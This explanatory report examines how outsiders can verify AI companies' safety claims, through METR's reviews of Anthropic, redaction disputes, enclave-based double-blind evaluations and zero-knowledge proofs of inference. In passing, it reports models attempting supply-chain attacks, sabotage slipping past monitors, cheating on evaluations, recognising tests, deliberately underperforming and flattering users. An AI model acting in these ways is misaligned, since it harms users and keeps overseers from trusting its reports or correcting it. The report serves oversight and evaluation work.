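It is hard to find clear cases of outsiders rerunning a test from a system card and contradicting the published result, partly because few outsiders can get the same items, settings and model version. Epoch's FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models came close, but Epoch could explain the gap between its results and OpenAI's by how each ran the test, without suggesting that OpenAI had reported anything false.

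A more recent disagreement concerns GPT-6 Astra. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI praised the model for "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". But on 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than previous OpenAI models had.

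Both accounts could be accurate. GPT-6 Astra might respect boundaries more often than its predecessors in ordinary work and less often in the situations that the institute simulated. A developer can reasonably object that a simulation built to provoke bad behaviour is weak evidence of how common that behaviour is in normal use. But the developer needs to supply a figure for normal use, with the number of trials and a description of the tasks. OpenAI's phrase about task boundaries doesn't describe a test that an evaluator could rerun. If the company published the test behind it, the institute could repeat that test, and OpenAI could run the institute's simulation in return.

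## Reviews of safety claims from inside the company

Outsiders can't check some safety claims by rerunning a single test. When Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it combines test results, reports from its staff, descriptions of its safeguards and a good deal of judgement. To check such a claim, an evaluator has to review the argument, and may need documents and interviews more than access to the model.

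### How to check an argument

Suppose Corvid argues in a report that Heron is unlikely to do serious damage by sabotaging Corvid's own work. Corvid gives Heron a million tasks a year. It estimates that Heron attempts sabotage in one of every 100,000 tasks, or ten times a year, and that monitoring software catches 90% of the attempts. One attempt a year would then go unnoticed.

Plumb asks for the private draft and finds transcripts that Corvid plans to leave out of the public version. In several of them, the monitor missed obvious misconduct. After interviewing the staff who handle the monitor's alerts, Plumb decides that 60% is a more realistic catch rate, so four attempts a year would escape. Plumb then asks where the figure of one in 100,000 came from, and learns that Corvid took it from tests that Heron may have recognised as tests. If the true rate is ten times higher, the errors in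 the two estimates multiply and 40 attempts a year would escape, even though neither estimate looked unreasonable.

METR's reviews of Anthropic work in a similar way. METR considers whether Anthropic has given readers enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the conclusion. Separating these questions helps because a correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument. If Heron is harmless only because it isn't yet capable of much, attributing its safety to Corvid's safeguards will falsely reassure readers about the next model.

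Cotra doubts that "verifying" is the right word for this work. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence. METR has done some of this by red-teaming (deliberately attacking) the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI to find out what they miss. A similar exercise at Corvid could replace the disputed 90% with a measured figure.

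### Four reviews in a year

METR reviewed four of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and October 2026. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free tokens to run them.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR received | METR's conclusion |
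|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Agreed |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Additional non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
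| October 2026 | The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report only | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

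For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without the redactions, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. It had more access than in any of its previous evaluations. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within certain limits. This claim is harder to review because an evaluator can't look for counterexamples in a model that doesn't exist yet.

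In the March review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. METR disagreed most with Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

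METR reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that people read its review of the first. That is the right review for comparing companies, because the first version shows how well the company reasoned before an outsider helped improve its argument.

The evidence for METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for instance, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the work by itself.

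METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It changed its mind because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

In both spring reviews, METR relied partly on facts that anyone could have known. Its private access helped it more in exposing weak reasoning than in establishing that the models were safe. Some of the reassurance came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, because it rested on weeks of safe public use after the launch.

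The October review was narrower, and Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight". They made only minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, none of which altered a conclusion. They still called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, but its redactions to its own report had given the public too favourable an impression, which METR could correct only because it had read the internal version.

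### Four companies in one report

In early 2026 METR also tried reviewing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March. METR studied whether the AI agents that these companies use internally might deliberately cause harm there.

backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts about the project, lists six main findings under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covers the harmful actions that agents could take, and "motive" covers why they might try. An agent needs all three to cause deliberate harm, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of them. Corvid might be unable to prove that Heron has no bad motives, for example, but it could still stop Heron from changing important software without a person's approval.

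The companies approved what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no other editorial control over the report. METR stated that none of them had redacted anything else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A joint review lets METR ask several companies similar questions about the same period, which makes their answers easier to compare. But it's less useful for a scorecard if confidentiality prevents METR from saying which company has a weakness. If METR could write only that one of four companies had failed to monitor its agents properly, readers would not know whose grade to lower. That company could still learn what to fix from METR's private report.

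### The November assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR gathered evidence for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let METR interview researchers who could explain them. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it, even if it is never sold. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.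 METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One source of evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests using a method from Epoch AI. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

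METR was confident that the increase in Anthropic's pace did not come from scaling up training compute faster. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. However, one researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and an unusually slow period before October 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

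Staff who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with METR's figure of two, because a researcher who can prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

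Anthropic's public statement that the acceleration was "less than two" matched its best estimate, but it gave a definite answer to a question Anthropic had left open in private. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The indicator would have to be accurate to within about 1.5% to show that the true acceleration was below 2, and METR's own estimate from the test scores had a far wider margin of error. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

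A company that sets its own threshold has a reason to describe a result close to it as safely below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have known how close the decision was.

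### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact in the October review. METR says Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November study, and Anthropic did so, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The two studies contained different kinds of evidence, which probably explains much of the contrast. In October METR assessed one document and mainly published its own criticisms, while in November it drew on training measurements and the scores of unreleased models, information that rivals would like to see. Ranking companies by how little they redact would therefore be a mistake, because a company could get a perfect record by showing evaluators nothing sensitive.

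Readers need other ways to judge a redaction. METR's statement at the top of the November study provides four pieces of information:

- Anthropic could redact any non-public information.
- It had used this right extensively.
- The redacted material included most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions.
- Anthropic said it had aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

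METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent removal because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust, though not whether the redactions were justified. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

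The redactions matter more for some conclusions than for others. METR could publish its estimate of 1.9 from the test scores, along with the uncertainty around it. But its staff also used redacted evidence to reach their overall judgement and to decide how much of the increase came from AI. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, but outsiders can't see it to find out.

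Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If the missing passages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could help rivals do the same, which would increase the danger METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on these grounds. Withholding such information also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which concern decided any particular redaction.

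Cotra had argued in September that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make it hard to exchange details privately. Common safety standards would therefore require companies to publish enough for others to repeat their methods. Companies can do this more easily for a method of monitoring agents than for evidence about faster research, because the measurements of research speed may be valuable trade secrets. Anthropic could still say which redactions conceal techniques and which conceal only results. A chart of past progress, for example, might reveal much less to a rival than a description of how Anthropic achieved it.

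### The request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete study. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter for the company, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave only this reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify.

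Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks.

Byrne makes a good point, because the reason White gave is a reason against publication. If Anthropic fears that a committee of politicians would leak the material or struggle to interpret it, the company could show the redacted passages to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with it on the security of its models. The institute could then tell the committee whether METR had described the hidden evidence fairly, and whether the institute itself would have drawn the same conclusions.

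### Whether METR can act as a check

Readers depend more on METR's independence when they can see less of the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and gave four reasons why METR could not do this job.

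Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants.

Another objection concerns METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, their main product, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the RAND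 Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

The remaining objections concern capacity and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. METR caught the miscounted survey response, called the company's evidence inadequate, and disclosed that Anthropic had been less certain in private about the factor of 2. Still, METR agreed in all five risk reviews that the risk was low. That judgment may be correct, but the reviews can't show how METR would behave if it believed a model was too dangerous to release.

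Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The need for expertise helps to explain the choice of METR, since people who understand the most advanced models are likely to know others in the same small field. Expertise doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but METR could reduce it by keeping staff with close friends at Anthropic off the reviews and by publishing the value of the tokens it receives. Common rules would help too, but Bak-Coleman found that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is lenient about family and friends and doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

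Paying evaluators in cash creates a more obvious conflict of interest than giving them free tokens. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A shared fund could also pay for METR's tokens, so METR would not need to accept them as gifts.

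EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Whether six people are enough depends on what METR tries to do. They can't watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do, but they can investigate a few important claims thoroughly, as a financial auditor checks a sample of transactions, provided that they choose the claims and Anthropic can't predict which ones.

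Gyges ranks the lack of legal power last among the objections, but it seems the hardest to answer. METR's right to disclose redactions is useful only while it has something to report on, and Anthropic can still require some redactions under the new arrangement. Gyges suggests a legal agreement that gives an auditor enforceable powers. Even without a new law, Anthropic could guarantee METR access for a fixed term and let METR publish the reason if Anthropic ended the arrangement early.

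## Technical proofs that a test was run on a given model

Even an evaluator working in a developer's offices may have to trust the developer's claim that the model being tested is the one customers will get. Plumb can verify even less, because it can only send requests to Corvid's servers. Corvid won't hand over the weights of its model, Heron, and Plumb doesn't want to hand over its hidden requests, but the public wants proof that the hidden test ran on Heron.

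Both companies have good reasons for secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a growing number of organisations see weight security as a matter of national security. Plumb's requests lose much of their value once Corvid has read them. Engineers have developed two main ways around this. The test can run inside sealed hardware that neither side can look into, or the developer can attach a mathematical proof to each reply.

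### The building blocks

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that can be used to identify it. If Corvid changed a single number in Heron's weights, the hash would be completely different. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so Corvid can publish Heron's hash without revealing the weights. But a hash does not show what a file does or who is using it, so Corvid could publish the hash of one model and sell another.

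A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a small encrypted computer inside a larger one. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

Attestation lets outsiders check which program is running in the enclave. The chip calculates a hash of the enclave's software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's help and compare the hash with that of a program whose code they have read.

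*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Corvid could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply, while keeping the weights secret. This requires trusting mathematics instead of a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the reply.

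### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl and colleagues, who work at the University of Cambridge, designed a complete procedure around enclaves. For Heron it would work like this:

1. **Preparing the model.** If Heron is too big for the enclave, Corvid sends it in encrypted form to an enclave that quantises it, which means storing each weight less precisely to save space. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
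2. **Loading the model and the test.** A fresh enclave creates a public key and a matching secret key, and publishes the public one in an attestation. Corvid and Plumb each check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. Corvid then encrypts the model, and Plumb encrypts its requests and scoring code, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. **Running the test.** The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off space that stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the program. Only one overall result comes out.
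4. **Publishing the result.** The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the requests and the scoring code to the result, and adds it to a public log.
5. **Serving customers.** Corvid loads Heron into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement that links the model, its test result, the request and the reply.

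A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a high-scoring model could show that last statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The design has six security goals.

| Goal | What it means for Heron |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed result includes a hash of Heron's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result applies to one approved version of Plumb's test |
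| Confidentiality | Plumb can't read the weights and Corvid can't read the test |
| Transparency | Anyone can see the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software to check it |
| Statelessness | The enclave starts each session empty, so no earlier requests remain in it |
| Output verifiability | Customers can confirm that a reply came from the audited model |

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who sends enough requests may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from its replies, and that an enclave does not prevent this.

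One prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model received 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and harmful replies.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge questions correct | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
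| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Graphics chip (GPU), uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the enclave's extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave. At the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

For a short test, the extra cost is small but the delay is long. If Plumb's 400 hidden requests and Heron's replies came to 100,000 tokens, running the test in the enclave would cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents and take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Most of the delay comes from using ordinary processors, since the enclave alone reduced the speed by only a tenth. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that runs on GPUs with built-in enclave support to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

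Compression is a more serious problem for a scorecard. The enclave's model scored 7.5 points lower than the full model on the knowledge test, partly because of compression and partly because it could read less text at once. The attestation from the first step would prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. Plumb should therefore test the full Heron if that is the version Corvid sells.

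### Google's double-blind pilots

Evaluators and developers have since tried this approach with models and tests that they wanted to keep secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used an open model and public questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute to run the test in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The model was GPT-2, a small and very old one that stood in for Anthropic's own, and the questions were about biology.

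In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with confidential prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts it had written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

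The evaluators' prompts would normally have passed through Google's servers, and outsiders couldn't have checked whether Google kept its promise not to record them. An attestation gives the evaluators evidence that the program in the enclave has no way to save the prompts for Google.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilots, explains that an enclave does not guarantee this by itself. The two sides also need a procedure for deciding what goes in and what comes out. For example, if Plumb's scoring code could print anything, it could print Heron's weights. In the pilots, each side used OpenMined's PySyft software to submit its material, approve the other's code and run the test.

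The pilots are an advance because both sides had something to lose if the protection failed, but they do not show that the method works for the largest models. Flash-Lite is a light, low-cost version of Gemini, whereas the largest models need many GPUs working together. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential testing needed "significant efficiency improvements" before evaluators could use it on frontier systems. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

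Secrecy on both sides also makes errors in the test harder to find. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Under those rules, Corvid's engineers would never have found the ordinary coursework that Plumb had labelled as harmful. Plumb could still show Corvid a random sample of its requests, as it did before, and use the enclave for the rest.

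### FlashProve and proofs without an enclave

Zero-knowledge proofs were at first far too slow for most tests. In 2024 researchers demonstrated a system that could prove a model's score on a test without revealing the weights. It used zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the person who made them. Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 paper whose method took 150 seconds per token to prove the output of an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. At that rate, proving a 200-token reply would take more than eight hours.

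Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, a much faster system built with the company StarkWare and researchers from EPFL and MIT. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. An earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in roughly nine seconds.

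With FlashProve, the developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. This step takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After the model replies to a request, the developer produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply. The person checking the proof needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

Much of FlashProve's speed comes from not having to process all of Maverick's parameters, since the model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve also handles many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, but only 17 for a single request.

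If Heron were a similar model, Corvid could prove its replies to all 400 of Plumb's hidden requests in about an hour, provided each request and reply together fit within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. The proofs would take up about 7.5 gigabytes. Plumb would need 17 seconds to check each one, or just under two hours to check them all one after another.

Corvid could not afford to do this for every customer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a reply took between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as generating it. But FlashProve produces proofs after the replies are generated, so customers could pick replies at random and ask for proof of only those. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7–9% to Corvid's GPU time. If Corvid had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks would have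 a 95% chance of exposing it. Corvid must not know in advance which replies customers will check, or it could use the real Heron only for those.

The limit of 1,024 tokens rules out many of the most important safety tests. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, models could use up to 100 million tokens. The start-up Attestable announced a rival system in August 2026 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze, but that is still much too low for such a test.

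Another limitation of FlashProve is that it hides Heron's weights from Plumb but doesn't hide Plumb's requests from Corvid, which has to read them to answer them and produce the proofs. An evaluator with a held-out set would still need an enclave, or would have to stop treating the set as held-out after the test. FlashProve is more useful for confirming that customers get the model an evaluator tested. Plumb could buy access to Heron under another name, ask for proofs and check them against the commitment from its own test.

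A fault in the software could make a false proof look valid. Anthropic's team reduced this risk by using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the main security properties and to build a slow but carefully verified checking program. This program agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

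A simpler check is to rerun some of the requests and compare the replies, but the same model can answer the same request differently. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a statistical check that takes little compute, cites an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, even though its settings were supposed to remove randomness. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces such differences to the way chips round numbers, and shows that software can reproduce the rounding exactly. An inspector could then treat any mismatch as a warning sign. But someone has to load the weights onto the inspector's machine, so this check is better suited to a government body that the developer trusts than to Plumb.

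### Trusting the hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could sign a false score. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including one that recovers secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. When researchers discover a flaw, users can reject attestations from the affected versions, but that doesn't help an evaluator whose test has already leaked.

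Running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make a false score harder to produce, because users could choose whose signature to trust. It would also increase the risk of a leak, because every enclave would contain the model and the test, and a thief would need to break into only one.

Another weakness of the Google pilots was that the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the company under test supplied part of the system meant to keep the prompts from it. This doesn't mean Google could read the prompts, since the GPU came from Nvidia and the attestation was meant to expose software changes. Still, a sceptic would find the result more convincing if the enclave ran in a cloud that neither the developer nor the evaluator owned.

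*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that even rival governments could trust. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would monitor the data going in and out and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key. The design would be open so that every government could inspect it, and all sides would monitor the supply chain.

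Such chips could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could test a model regularly during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. That would prevent a developer from skipping a test or delaying it until after launch. But this hardware does not yet exist, and they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Until then, most evaluators will depend on a few chip and cloud companies, some of which build AI models themselves.

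### A proven score can still mislead

An enclave would have certified Plumb's original score of 80% for Heron despite the mislabelled coursework questions. The signature would have been genuine, and it might have made people less willing to question the score. An evaluator should therefore have someone else check its test items before sealing them in an enclave.

A proof also can't show whether Corvid tuned Heron to the test. Plumb found the tuning by comparing Heron's results on the sample with those on the hidden set, and it would have missed the difference if the enclave had released only one combined score. Plumb could avoid this by writing its scoring code to report the two results separately.

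Enclaves are better at preventing a developer from testing ten versions and publishing the best score. Plumb has to load its test each time, so Corvid can't run it in secret. If the enclave also adds every result to the public log, readers can see all ten scores.

Sometimes only a person reading the transcripts will notice a problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half after reviewers found that the model had cheated, and an enclave that released only a total would have certified the higher figure. Plumb could ask the enclave to send it the encrypted replies. Corvid might worry that the test code would hide pieces of the weights in those replies, but any leak would be tiny, because the replies to 400 requests take up less than a megabyte and even the compressed Llama model in the Cambridge prototype is about 4 gigabytes.

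Heron may also recognise the test and behave unusually well, or fail on purpose to hide a dangerous skill. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They think their hardware might be able to confirm that a developer had not trained a model to underperform, but this would be very hard to do without exposing private details of the training.

The product that customers use includes more than the weights. Corvid adds filters and standing instructions, and can change either without changing the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable. According to the card, the system would silently make the model's answers worse if a classifier detected someone using it for "frontier LLM development". A proof that covers only the weights might not reveal a change like this.

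Corvid could include the filters and instructions in the hash so the proof would cover the whole product. But developers may update filters often, for instance to block a new attack, and every update would change the hash. Plumb would then have to repeat the test each time or publish a score for a version customers no longer use. As a practical compromise, Corvid could hash the weights, filters and instructions separately and publish a new hash whenever one of them changes. After a filter update, customers could then see that Heron's filters had changed since Plumb's test but its weights had not.

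## How control of the model weights affects a score

Without such hashes, readers of Plumb's scorecard must rely on Corvid's word that the name "Heron" still refers to the model Plumb tested. Because Corvid holds the weights, it chooses which checkpoint Plumb tests, what customers get afterwards, and how long anyone can use the scored version. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Anyone can then rerun the test on the same file, but they can also alter it to remove the model's safeguards.

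### When the name stays and the model changes

Developers can update a closed model without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT showed the same name throughout. Results from a flattery test run the week before the update would have been accurate only for the old version, which ChatGPT users were no longer getting.

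Some unannounced changes make a model safer. If Plumb tells Corvid about a way past Heron's filters and Corvid blocks it overnight, customers are better off, and the score Plumb published is too low. Some developers let customers request a dated snapshot of a model, which should keep the weights fixed, but the filters around the snapshot can still change.

A developer can also withdraw a closed model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down its original Codex programming models, which researchers had used in published experiments. After complaints, it kept the models available to researchers. If Corvid withdrew Heron during a dispute over Plumb's 89% figure, outsiders could still check how Plumb had graded the saved replies, but they could not test Heron on new requests.

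Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the score it advertises may belong to a different version. Meta tested 27 variants privately on Arena before releasing the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. It advertised an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place, but that score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement called the version experimental, but readers could easily assume the score described the model they could download. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests and changed its own rules. When Arena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

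Outsiders could run the released Maverick themselves and compare its replies with those on Arena, so they noticed within days that the two versions differed. If Maverick had been closed, they would have needed Meta's servers for the comparison, and Meta could have changed the model there. Arena's votes measure what people like, but a developer could just as easily submit an unusually cautious version of a model to a test of refusals.

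### Model equality testing

Ordinary customers also face the problem of checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant, or a different company's model. A good check should detect these without flagging honest providers.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference copy, and collects several replies to each prompt. Because one model can answer the same prompt differently, the auditor compares the two whole collections, using a simple measure of similarity such as the share of positions at which two replies have the same character. Let A be the average similarity between two replies from the reference, B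 the average between two from the service, and C the average between one of each. The test then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = A + B − 2C

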